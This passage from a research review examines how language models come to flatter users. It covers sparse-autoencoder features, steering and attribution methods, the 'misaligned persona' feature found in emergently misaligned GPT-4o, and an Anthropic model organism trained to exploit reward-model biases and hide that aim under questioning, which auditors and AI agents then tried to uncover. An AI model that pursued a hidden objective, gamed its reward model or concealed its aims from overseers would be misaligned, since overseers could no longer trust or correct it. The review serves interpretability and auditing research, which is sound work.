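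The share of changed answers is harder to interpret. Base Llama's share rose by almost 20 points even though its logits changed very little, presumably because its two answers were often nearly tied. Post-trained Llama hardly changed its answers to the false claims, even though its logits changed much more. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that a model switches to a suggested answer only if the push towards it is at least as large as the lead of the model's own answer.

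They also found that post-training multiplied these leads by about two to twenty in 13 versions of open models. A post-trained model's logits might therefore respond more to steering in any direction. That could explain Llama's result on the forum verdicts, where the effect was about 12 times as large after post-training. It can't explain Gemma's, because 0.0006 times 20 is only 0.012, and multiplying −0.09 by a positive number can't give 5.22. Steering both versions with random features would measure this general sensitivity, but Sun and colleagues report random steering only for the post-trained models.

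The suppression figures are less consistent. For the forum verdicts, removing the addressee feature reduced the sycophancy feature's activation in all four models, and the reduction was larger after post-training. Base Llama already had a suppression of 0.64, so at least part of the link existed before post-training. For the false answers, post-trained Llama showed the expected link but base Llama didn't.

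Gemma's results on the false answers contradict the pattern. Removing the addressee feature nearly tripled the sycophancy feature's activation in the base model and raised it by 11% in the post-trained one. Sun and colleagues note that the increase was smaller after post-training, but it was not suppression. Because the measure divides by the original activation, a tiny change in a barely active feature could also produce a large negative value, and the paper doesn't give the activations themselves.

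This experiment assumes that a feature from the base model's autoencoder keeps its meaning after post-training. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) offers some support from the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the model's activity with a base autoencoder's reconstruction increased prediction error by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat version. But the test used ordinary web text, and autoencoders may transfer less well in the last layers, where Llama's sycophancy feature is. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a different kind of language model and found that base autoencoders worked about as well as ones trained on the post-trained model, except at the deepest layer.

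The sycophancy feature may match less closely between base and post-trained models than the addressee feature does. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in each version that separate prompts where the post-trained model follows a misleading cue from prompts where it resists. The average cosine between the base and post-trained directions was only 0.04 to 0.10 in four model families, including Gemma and Llama.

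A crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both models, would allow a more direct comparison. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that standard crosscoders wrongly label some features as existing only in the chat model, and that a BatchTopK version largely avoids this.

Even a well-matched feature is only part of how a model recognises an addressee. The directions for the three cues are mostly close to perpendicular within each model, so raising one leaves the others largely unchanged. The base model might connect an addressee to sycophancy through an untested direction.

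### Training with "John" instead of "user"

Sun and colleagues examined whether sycophancy depends on the particular addressee by post-training Gemma 2 2B and 9B themselves, replacing the role name "user" with "John". They first used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies, and then preference training, which teaches it to favour the better of two replies. They tested the resulting models with John and with five other names from different cultures.

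The 9B model's validation score was 0.49 with John and averaged 0.49 with the other names. The 2B model's scores were 0.29 and 0.27. The 2B model's later layers attended less to John's role tag than to the other names' role tags, but this made little difference to its sycophancy.

The team concludes that the presence of an addressee matters, whoever it is. Every condition had an addressee, so the experiment provides better evidence that the addressee's identity doesn't matter than that its presence does. The models may have learned to write assistant-style replies in this format, whatever name appears in it. Showing the same trained model the same posts without an addressee would test whether presence matters.

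Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the 9B model's validation score from 0.04 to 0.45. Yang and colleagues found that validation and indirectness rose sharply at this stage in three other model families. They caution that many of the example replies come from models that had already undergone preference training, so preference training may still influence sycophancy through the data.

Other forms of sycophancy changed differently during post-training. The 9B model dropped a similar share of its correct answers at each stage: 0.58 before post-training, 0.59 after fine-tuning and 0.55 after preference training. In OLMo-3 7B, sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

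### An existing detector with a new effect

In these experiments, both the base and post-trained versions of each model can recognise an addressee, but raising a feature associated with that ability increases sycophancy much more reliably after post-training. This effect seems to appear almost entirely after post-training in Gemma, while some of it may already exist in Llama's base model. A feature can therefore keep detecting the same thing but start or stop causing sycophancy when training changes the layers that use it.

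Some sycophancy is present before post-training. Huang and Cai followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, and found that most already yielded to users before post-training, which then increased the tendency in some and reduced it in others. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. But the base models that could be measured mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, whereas every post-trained version gave way more often than its base at the same level of certainty.

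Steering can also make a base model more sycophantic if the direction is suitable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) took sycophancy directions from early versions of OLMo-3 7B and used them to steer both the base model and its post-trained descendants. They scaled the strength to the typical length of the residual stream in the model they were steering, a control that Sun and colleagues don't report. If base Gemma is similar, it doesn't respond to the addressee feature because that feature is only weakly linked to sycophancy, not because the model is generally unable to be sycophantic.

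In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in Llama 3.1 8B without using an autoencoder. They studied the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that carry a stated opinion to the point where the model answers. They replaced a head's output with the output it produced when the same question was asked without the opinion, then measured how far the model's preference returned to the correct answer, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full recovery). The ten strongest of these heads in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The heads that retrieve the answer had almost the same effect in both versions, 0.118 and 0.117.

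Choosing heads for their strength in the post-trained model probably exaggerates the increase. A line fitted through all the early heads suggests that effects grew by about a third. Even so, post-training seems to have strengthened the model's use of an existing opinion signal without changing answer retrieval. This evidence is about agreement, and nobody has run the same comparison for praise.

The closest precedent among autoencoder features concerns refusals. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature in base Gemma 2 2B that is active on names the model can't recall facts about. Steering the chat version with this feature, at about twice the norm of the residual stream, made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the chat model's weights greatly reduced its refusals. The effects were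 weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

This feature differs from F15356, a detector that Galeone and colleagues later found in the same chat model. F15356 responded to invented names but didn't control refusals. Two features in one model can therefore detect nearly the same thing but have different effects, just as one feature's effects can differ before and after training.

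Removing the feature showed that the chat model relied on it for ordinary refusals. Sun and colleagues also removed their addressee directions, but measured only how well the model could then name an addressee. Scoring the edited post-trained models for sycophancy would show whether the unedited models depend on those directions to reassure users or give in to them.

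## Finding which features caused a reply: OpenAI's attribution method

Sun and colleagues chose their addressee features by how much the features' activation differed between two sets of texts. Researchers at OpenAI used a similar rule in 2025 to study harmful fine-tuning. They later used attribution, an established method, to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular reply.

### The misaligned persona feature in GPT-4o

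Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. The models also gave misaligned replies (ones that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts) on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on insecure code.

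To find the features responsible, the team used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the base model. They ran each model on 44 prompts that might provoke misaligned replies and computed every feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta f_i=\bar f_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

The team averaged this difference over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one, at 0.4 times the typical length of the residual stream vector. They retested the 40 features that produced the most misalignment at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. The final list contained the ten strongest features.

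The paper calls the strongest feature the "toxic persona", and OpenAI's public summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), calls it the "misaligned persona". The feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a German airman who laughs about firing on a crowd in an English market square and a fictional schemer who plans to trap a boy into marriage. In conversations with a chatbot, it is most active when a user tells the model to play a character without moral limits.

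Raising this feature made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. When a prompt offered it a single wish, its reply was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature's direction from the misaligned models reduced their misaligned replies, almost to zero in the model trained on insecure code but by less in the one trained on bad legal advice.

The praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is similar, since it is active on quotes from courtiers and makes the assistant talk like one. The evidence for the misaligned persona feature is stronger, because its activation rose in models that misbehaved without steering, and steering against it reduced the misbehaviour. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models gave no misaligned replies on the test. A feature that can cause a behaviour may therefore become more active before the behaviour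 appears.

### What activation difference misses

A feature's increase in activation was a poor predictor of its effect. The misaligned persona feature ranked tenth by this measure, and none of the nine features above it were among the final ten. Six of the final ten ranked between 249th and 573rd, so a shortlist of 100 would have missed them. The team didn't test features ranked below 1,000th.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between a feature's rank and its steering effect in four open models. The researchers compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same subject, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth in all three subjects, but raising it made at most 10.4% of replies misaligned.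 A feature for megalomaniacal declarations ranked between 74th and 330th, but raising it made up to 35.9% of replies misaligned.

They also tested 50 random features from the 200 with the largest increases in each of three models. For each feature, they measured the highest misalignment rate it could produce without making too many replies incoherent. These rates averaged 0.2% or less for the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the features they had picked by reading labels. Labels therefore helped narrow the search, but only about a fifth of the picked features caused misalignment.

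The strongest feature in Llama 3.1 8B was labeled "propagandistic praise" and was active on text full of grandiose titles. Raising it made 24.6% of replies misaligned, and subtracting it from a model trained on bad medical advice cut the rate from 22.9% to 2.9%. The team scored misalignment but not flattery, so it is unknown whether the feature also makes the model praise its users.

A feature can become more active without causing anything. Fine-tuning changes a model's format and vocabulary as well as its behavior, and a feature that only detects villainous language will be more active once the model starts writing it. Conversely, a small increase in activation can have a large effect if later layers are very sensitive to the feature.

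A behaviour can also appear because a feature that normally prevents it has weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature with the largest fall is normally very active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Strengthening it in the misaligned models reduced misalignment to below 1%. But many of the features that restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when OpenAI subtracted them from the original GPT-4o. OpenAI calls these features protective rather than active drivers. A model might flatter because a feature that supports frank criticism has weakened, and a search for features active on flattery would miss that feature.

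### From removing a feature to a first-order estimate

Activation difference also requires two closely related models, only one of which shows the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid this requirement by starting from replies that a single model has written. For a reply $C$, they use the loss

$$L_C=-\log P(C\mid\text{prompt}),$$

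which goes up when the reply becomes less likely. If removing a feature from the model's processing of the prompt raises the loss, the feature was helping to produce the reply.

Let $x_t$ be the residual stream at prompt token $t$ and $\bar x$ its average over a wide range of prompts. If the feature's direction $d_i$ has length 1, the amount of the feature present at that token, compared with the average, is

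$$s_{i,t}=(x_t-\bar x)\cdot d_i.$$

To remove the feature, one sets this amount to zero:

$$x'_t=x_t-s_{i,t}\,d_i.$$

This is called mean ablation because it returns the state along $d_i$ to its average value instead of to zero. The exact effect on the reply is $L_C(x'_t)-L_C(x_t)$, but measuring it for every feature would take about two million more model runs per token.

Attribution replaces these runs with an estimate. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient $g_t$, which contains the slope of the loss with respect to every entry of $x_t$. For a small change, the effect is approximately the slope times the size of the change:

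$$L_C(x'_t)-L_C(x_t)\approx g_t\cdot(x'_t-x_t)=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,s_{i,t}$$

The right-hand side is the feature's attribution at token $t$. The factor $-(g_t\cdot d_i)$ is the sensitivity, meaning how much the log-probability of the reply would rise per unit of the feature added. The factor $s_{i,t}$ is how active the feature was. A feature gets a high attribution only if it was active and the reply was sensitive to it. Ranking by sensitivity alone would also pick out features that could have produced the reply but were inactive.

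Averaging over the $T$ tokens of the prompt gives the feature's attribution for the whole reply, $A_i(C)$. Many features with a high value will simply help the model write any sensible answer to the prompt. To filter them out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take a second reply $C'$ to the same prompt, without the unwanted behaviour, and subtract its attribution:

$$\Delta A_i=A_i(C)-A_i(C')=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\left(g_t^{C}-g_t^{C'}\right)\cdot d_i\right)s_{i,t}$$

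They then average $\Delta A_i$ over many prompts. For one prompt, $T\,\Delta A_i$ estimates how much removing the feature from every prompt token would lower $\log\left(P(C)/P(C')\right)$, the log-odds of the bad reply against the good one.

Both replies share a prompt, so $s_{i,t}$ is the same for both and only the gradients differ. The calculation doesn't include activations during the reply, so a feature that only responds to flattering words as the model writes them gets no attribution, though it would rank highly in a comparison of activations on flattering and neutral replies. But the method can miss a cause that becomes active only after the reply has begun, such as a feature that leads from one compliment to the next.

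### A constructed example

Suppose a user shares a mediocre poem, and the model gives one gushing reply and one fair reply. The numbers in the table are invented, and the prompt is only one token long to keep the arithmetic simple. Each attribution is the amount present times the sensitivity.

| Feature | Amount present | Sensitivity, gushing reply | Sensitivity, fair reply | Attribution, gushing reply | Attribution, fair reply | Difference |
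|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| User hoping for approval | 3.0 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 1.20 |
| Lavish praise | 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.60 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.15 |

The poetry feature is by far the most active, but it makes both replies more likely by almost the same amount. Removing it would reduce the odds of the gushing reply over the fair one by only about 6%. Removing the feature for a user hoping for approval would divide those odds by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3.

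In a steering experiment, adding two units of the lavish praise feature would multiply the odds of the gushing reply by $e^{2(0.9+0.6)}$, or about 20, compared with 2.2 for the approval feature. But the lavish praise feature was almost inactive when the model read this prompt, so it had little to do with the gushing reply. Steering can therefore identify features that are able to cause flattery, but it takes attribution to estimate which ones did so in this case.

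### Unwanted validation of a user's beliefs

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They sampled 148 pairs of replies, each with one unwanted validation and one appropriate answer to the same prompt, and selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. For comparison, they also selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between this model and a separate, well-behaved model.

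The researchers tested both lists by steering. They subtracted each feature from the misbehaving model to see whether validation became rarer, and added it to the well-behaved model to see whether validation became more common. In both tests, more features from the attribution list than from the other list had the expected effect, and the average effect was larger. The same was true in their other case study, on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information.

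Part of attribution's advantage in this comparison may come from the paired replies rather than from using gradients, because the attribution list came from pairs of replies by one model, while the activation list came from comparing two models. Activation differences can't be computed the same way for these pairs, because the activations on a shared prompt are identical. Comparing activations during the replies instead would also pick up features that only detect validation.

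Steering is also a favourable test for attribution. The attribution score has two factors: how sensitive the reply is to a feature, and how much of the feature was present. Features that the reply is sensitive to tend to steer well, but the amount originally present matters much less when an experimenter adds or subtracts a fixed amount. So the steering results support the claim that attribution finds features that can change the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that those features caused the original replies.

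The feature with the largest attribution difference, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" feature, was not about flattery. Its direction points to words such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "utterly". It is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it makes a model write aggressive, incendiary text. It increased unwanted validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. It also ranked first in the study of broad misalignment, where it increased misaligned replies by 53%.

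They find this overlap surprising and don't explain it. The feature might promote emphatic language, and an emphatic reply to someone's opinion may be more likely to endorse it without reservation. Or it might suppress the measured tone in which an assistant normally raises objections. Researchers could test these explanations by steering the model with the feature while it replies to a belief that an angry commentator would attack. The model should condemn the belief strongly if the feature promotes emphasis, but still validate it if the feature suppresses objections.

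The behaviour in this study is closer to sycophantic agreement than to sycophantic praise, so the result doesn't identify a cause of flattery. But it does show that searching feature labels for words such as "flattery" or "validation" could miss the feature with the largest effect.

### Where the estimate can fail

The estimate assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the feature's average level and its actual level. Suppose the first unit of a feature raises the log-odds of flattery by 2 and further units have no effect. At three units, the slope is zero and so is the attribution, but removing the feature would lower the log-odds by 2. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention one solution, integrated gradients, which averages the slope over the whole path. Here the average slope from zero to three units is $2/3$, and multiplying by three gives the correct answer of 2.

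The method also simplifies the autoencoder. It doesn't use the feature's activation $f_i$, but measures how far the whole residual stream lies along $d_i$. Leaving out the token position,

$$x\cdot d_i=b^{\mathrm{dec}}\cdot d_i+f_i(x)+\sum_{j\neq i}f_j(x)\,d_j\cdot d_i+(x-\hat x)\cdot d_i.$$

The sum contains every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $d_i$, so the method can attribute a similar feature's effect to an inactive feature. This could easily happen with groups of related features, such as the sarcasm features in GPT-4o, whose directions are much more alike than those of random features.

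The last term comes from the reconstruction error. If a cause of flattery lies mostly in the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, it may appear only as small attributions scattered over many features. Using $f_i$ itself and treating the error as a separate item would make this visible:

$$-g\cdot(x-b^{\mathrm{dec}})=\sum_i f_i(x)\left(-g\cdot d_i\right)\;-\;g\cdot(x-\hat x)$$

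If the error accounts for most of the difference between flattering and fair replies, the features explain little of the flattery. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe some studies of feature circuits that keep the error in their calculations for this reason.

Attribution and removal can both underestimate the effect of redundant features. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an autoencoder can split one concept among several features, so removing a single feature may understate the concept's role. If two active features are each enough to cause flattery, both attributions are close to zero and removing either feature changes little. Their effect would show only if both were removed together.

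The result also depends on which replies are compared. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using replies sampled from the model itself, because the aim is to explain what the model did. Even then, the paired replies may differ in more than flattery. If the flattering replies are also longer, features that promote length will get some of the credit. Each prompt must also be able to produce both kinds of reply, so the method leaves out prompts on which the model always flatters, and flattery on those prompts may have different causes.

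### Removing features at their natural strength

OpenAI's steering experiments subtract a fixed amount of a feature's direction, which affects the model even where the feature was inactive. Clamping the feature to zero removes only the activation that was there, so it is a closer test of whether the feature contributed to a reply. It is also a much smaller change than clamping the feature far above its natural range.

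Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used this kind of removal to separate features that a detector relies on from features that affect the answer. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false. They then ranked the autoencoder's features by how closely each feature's direction matched a classifier that detects truth in the model's internal state, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

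Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both detection and sensitivity changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equally large set that ranked highly only for detection changed 6%, and removing a random set changed 1%. Every answer was still either "True" or "False", so the removal hadn't made the output incoherent. The gap narrowed when the team chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, to 12.2% for features high on both, 8.5% for those high only on detection, and 1.0% for random ones.

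The share of changed answers fell when sets grew beyond about 96 features, because some of the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Tiwari and colleagues had ranked features by the size of the sensitivity and ignored its sign. Attribution keeps the sign, so an experimenter could use it to remove only the features that supported the flattering reply.

The comparison with random features is fairer if those features are normally just as active. Hoang and colleagues used matched controls of this kind with Gemma 2 2B. In one of their tests, the model had to work out from examples which label belonged to which words. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4% when they removed nine features that were active on at least 90% of the examples. When they instead removed nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly, accuracy was still 93.6% on average. They had chosen the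 first nine by activity alone, so activity can sometimes help identify features that cause a behavior, but they had to remove the features to confirm this.

The strongest available test of whether a feature drives flattery would combine attribution with this kind of removal. The experimenter would collect prompts that contain no instruction to flatter and to which the model sometimes gives excessive praise and sometimes a fair answer. They would use attribution on half of the prompts to select the features. On the other half, they would remove those features at their natural activation, sample new replies, and compare the flattery rate with the rate after removing equally active control features. They should remove the features across both the prompt and the reply, and also score the replies for deserved praise and harshness.

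If flattery fell clearly more than in the control condition, the features would be contributing to it when the model runs normally. If it didn't, the experimenter would have to remove larger groups of related features before ruling out a role. The test would need about 385 independent replies in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flattery rate from 50% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution on natural replies but confirmed their features only by steering, so their study of unwanted validation completes the first half of this test.

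## From a cause of flattery to a motive: the model trained to please its reward model

If removing a feature at its natural strength made a model flatter less, the feature would be a cause of the model's ordinary flattery, but the experiment wouldn't show whether the flattery served a purpose. A motive is a state that produces flattery as a means to some end, such as approval, and that would produce other behavior toward that end if flattery stopped working. This definition doesn't require the model to feel anything or be able to report the state.

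### Recognition, cause, tendency and motive

The phrase "sycophancy feature" can stand for four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises flattery | A feature that is active on flattery and inactive on near misses, such as deserved praise | Whether the feature affects what the model writes |
| The feature causes flattering text | More or less flattery when an experimenter changes the feature | Whether the model flatters without intervention |
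| The model has a standing tendency to flatter | Excessive praise in many ordinary conversations on varied subjects | Which internal states produce it, and whether it serves an end |
| The model flatters in order to gain something | Flattery that depends on what the model can gain by it, and that gives way to other behaviour when it gains nothing | What the end is, and whether the model is aware of it |

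These claims are largely independent. A model could flatter constantly because of features that nobody has found. It could also have a motive to flatter but rarely do so because flattery rarely benefits it.

The evidence for these claims also comes from different models. The praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet supports the first two, while the evidence for a standing tendency is the rate of excessive praise in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody has varied what Claude could gain by praising someone, so these findings don't show that a model flatters its users to win them over, although the label "sycophancy feature" may lead readers to that conclusion.

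Research on deception shows that a feature's label can be a poor guide to the behaviour it names. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) put models in a situation where lying helped them reach a goal. Features automatically labelled as related to deception were rarely active when the models lied, and steering more than 100 of them didn't prevent the lying. In a separate test on insider trading, unlabelled feature activations did separate deceptive replies from compliant ones, so the autoencoder had captured a difference that the labels didn't reflect.

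### Register, tendency or means

A model's flattery has three plausible interpretations. One is that it may be a *register*, a style of writing that certain contexts cue, as a letter to a king cues courtly phrases. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of excessive praise varied widely by subject, as we would expect if the subject cues the style.

The cause of flattery may instead be a *tendency*, a habit that training has strengthened across many contexts. Post-training greatly increased reassurance in Gemma 2 9B, and GPT-5.4 adjusted its praise only slightly to what users deserved. A habit of praising would explain both findings without requiring the models to represent what praise achieves.

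Or the model may flatter to win approval. Developers often train models on the judgments of people, or of programs that imitate those judgments, so a model could learn to seek good judgments by whatever means work. However, a behaviour that arose because it earned approval needn't aim at approval. People probably evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, but they rarely eat cake to get energy.

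The readings predict different outcomes when flattery stops earning approval. Retraining the model is a poor way to test them, because training can weaken a register, a habit or a strategy alike. A better test keeps the model as it is and changes the information it has.

| Change | Register | Tendency | Means to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that this user thinks less of replies that contain praise | Little change if the style of the conversation stays the same | Little change | Less flattery |
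| The model learns that this user admires blunt criticism | Little change | Little change | More blunt criticism |
| The setting no longer resembles one where people flatter | Less flattery | Flattery continues | Flattery continues if it still earns approval |
| Nobody's approval is at stake | Flattery continues if the style still cues it | Flattery continues | Less flattery |

One complication is that a model may treat information about a user's tastes as an instruction. An experimenter can control for this by giving the model similar information about someone whose approval doesn't matter. Suppose a user shares a poem along with a note about either the user or the user's sister, who will never see the reply. The note describes that person as either liking or disliking compliments. If $f$ is the flattery rate, with + for liking and − for disliking, the quantity of interest is

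$$\Delta=\left(f^{\text{user}}_{+}-f^{\text{user}}_{-}\right)-\left(f^{\text{sister}}_{+}-f^{\text{sister}}_{-}\right).$$

If the rates were, for example, 60% and 20% for the notes about the user and 50% and 45% for those about the sister, $\Delta$ would be (60 − 20) − (50 − 45) = 35 percentage points. If the word "compliments" merely cued a flattering style, it should do so for both sets of notes, and its effect should cancel out in the subtraction.

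A large $\Delta$ would be evidence that the model uses flattery as a means to some end, but wouldn't show what that end is. The model might be seeking approval, or it might be adapting its tone for the user's benefit, as a considerate assistant would. To tell these apart, the experimenter would need users for whom approval and benefit conflict, such as a poet who enjoys praise but will lose a competition without honest criticism.

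### A model with a planted aim

When a language model flatters, nobody knows in advance whether it has a motive. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training a version of Claude Haiku to have a specific aim and asking other researchers to find it. The aim was to get high scores from a reward model, a program that scores a language model's replies during training in place of human raters. Reward models imitate the raters imperfectly, so they have biases that a language model can exploit.

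*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of the training and reproduces them in Llama 3.3 70B. In the first stage, the model learned to predict invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The documents reported about 50 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate.

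In the second stage, the model learned to exploit most of these biases. Anthropic trained the original model on replies written under a special system prompt and then used reinforcement learning. The replication used preference training, which favoured replies that exploited more of the applicable biases. Both teams held out five biases, which their models read about but were not trained to exploit.

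The third stage trained the model to hide its aim when questioned. Hiding it was consistent with the aim of pleasing reward models, because one of the biases described in the documents was that reward models give very low scores to replies that admit to flaws in training.

### Generalisation to biases outside the training

As the original model learned to exploit the other biases, it also became more likely to act on the five held-out ones. One of these was a supposed preference for poems followed by a rhyming verse about the poem. When asked for a one-line poem, the trained model added such a verse about 85% of the time. The model had apparently learned something more general, such as "do what reward models like", since a separate habit for each trained bias wouldn't explain its behavior on the held-out ones.

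The replication produced a similar result only with preference training. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate high-scoring replies, it exploited the trained biases more and the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents. This suggests that a model can read about an aim and learn many habits that serve it without adopting the aim. However, the comparison may be flawed, because the team suspect that their filter missed some examples in which the model did not exploit a held-out bias, and imitating these would have taught it not to.

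The model could generalise to the held-out biases without pursuing reward. The documents are about AI systems trained with biased reward models, so the model may have learned that it is one of these systems and written what such a system would write. This explanation extends the register reading to a whole character. Testing on the held-out biases can't rule this out, because they appear in the same documents as the others.

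A better test uses preferences that the documents never mentioned. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed that some judge preferred, for example, bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the reply used bullet points. In some versions the judge was a reward model, and in others someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that follows any preference it reads about should do so equally often for every judge.

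During training, the gap between the original model's compliance with reward models and its compliance with other judges grew by 11 percentage points. This is the best evidence that the model's behaviour depended on whose approval was at stake. In the Llama replication, the increase was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. A model that generalises to the held-out biases therefore won't necessarily comply more with reward models than with other judges when it meets a new preference.

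In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend ran a similar test on the replication, with 750 replies for each of three judges. The model followed the stated preference in 80.0% of replies when it was attributed to reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers.

This null result is weak. Each prompt opened by stating what the judge preferred, which is close to an instruction, and there was no condition without a stated preference. The automatic checks were also easy to pass. A reply with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points, and one containing the word "might" counted as hedging. Each judge had 150 replies for each of five preferences, so a score of exactly 600 out of 750 would result if four checks always passed and the fifth always failed. Hoffend doesn't report results for each preference,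 so this is only a possibility. If it is right, the test could hardly have shown a difference between judges.

### How the auditors found the aim

Four teams of researchers investigated the original model without knowing what hidden aim Anthropic had trained into it, and three of them found it. Human auditors can play this auditing game only once, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the team ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The team had used this game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

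The most useful tools were interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data. In one successful run, an agent used the model's features to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions.

Sparse autoencoders seem to have helped agents little when they couldn't search the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) introduces a method that trains one language model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with these descriptions but no training data named the model's aim in 12% of runs, while agents that relied on conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did.

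The audited model was unusually easy to interpret in one respect, because its training data included documents that explained in plain English what it had learned to pursue. An auditor who found a feature for reward-model biases could search for those documents and read the explanation. A model that learned to flatter from ordinary ratings would have no such documents in its training data, so an auditor would learn much less from finding a feature.

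### Text about biases or the pursuit of reward

A feature that helps an auditor find the aim may only detect text about the aim. Anthropic examined this possibility in the original model using a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the model's feed-forward layers. The transcoder had 10 million features and was trained on pretraining text that included the invented documents but no conversations.

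On ordinary text, one feature was active almost exclusively where the text mentioned the Oxford study or its biases. But it was also active in all 100 of a set of short conversations in human-assistant format, whatever they were about. When the researchers removed the format and kept the same questions, it was active in only one. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain versions. Training had tied these features to the assistant character, so in conversations they weren't tracking a topic.

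When the researchers suppressed the features, the probability of continuing with the extra verse in the poem example fell from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the unmodified model told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%, both of which the documents describe as pleasing reward models. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. The features therefore helped cause the behaviour at their natural strength, which is better evidence than any published for a flattery feature.

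When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because of general recipe features that didn't depend on the bias features. The researchers concluded that training had produced a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in any recipe. The bias features still contributed a little, and steering against them changed the answer to "vegetables". One model can thus contain both a habit and a more general strategy that support the same behaviour. Only the intervention showed that the verse and the chocolate, which look equally strange to a user, depend on the bias features to different degrees.

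The replication's evidence is mostly about detection. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an existing autoencoder for Llama that had not been trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 features most active at the assistant token, they found one, number 30277, that is active exactly where the model exploits a bias, such as at an unnecessary decimal point or a film recommendation. It is also active where the documents mention the Oxford study or describe the biases. This suggests that the model has linked descriptions of the biases with acting on them.

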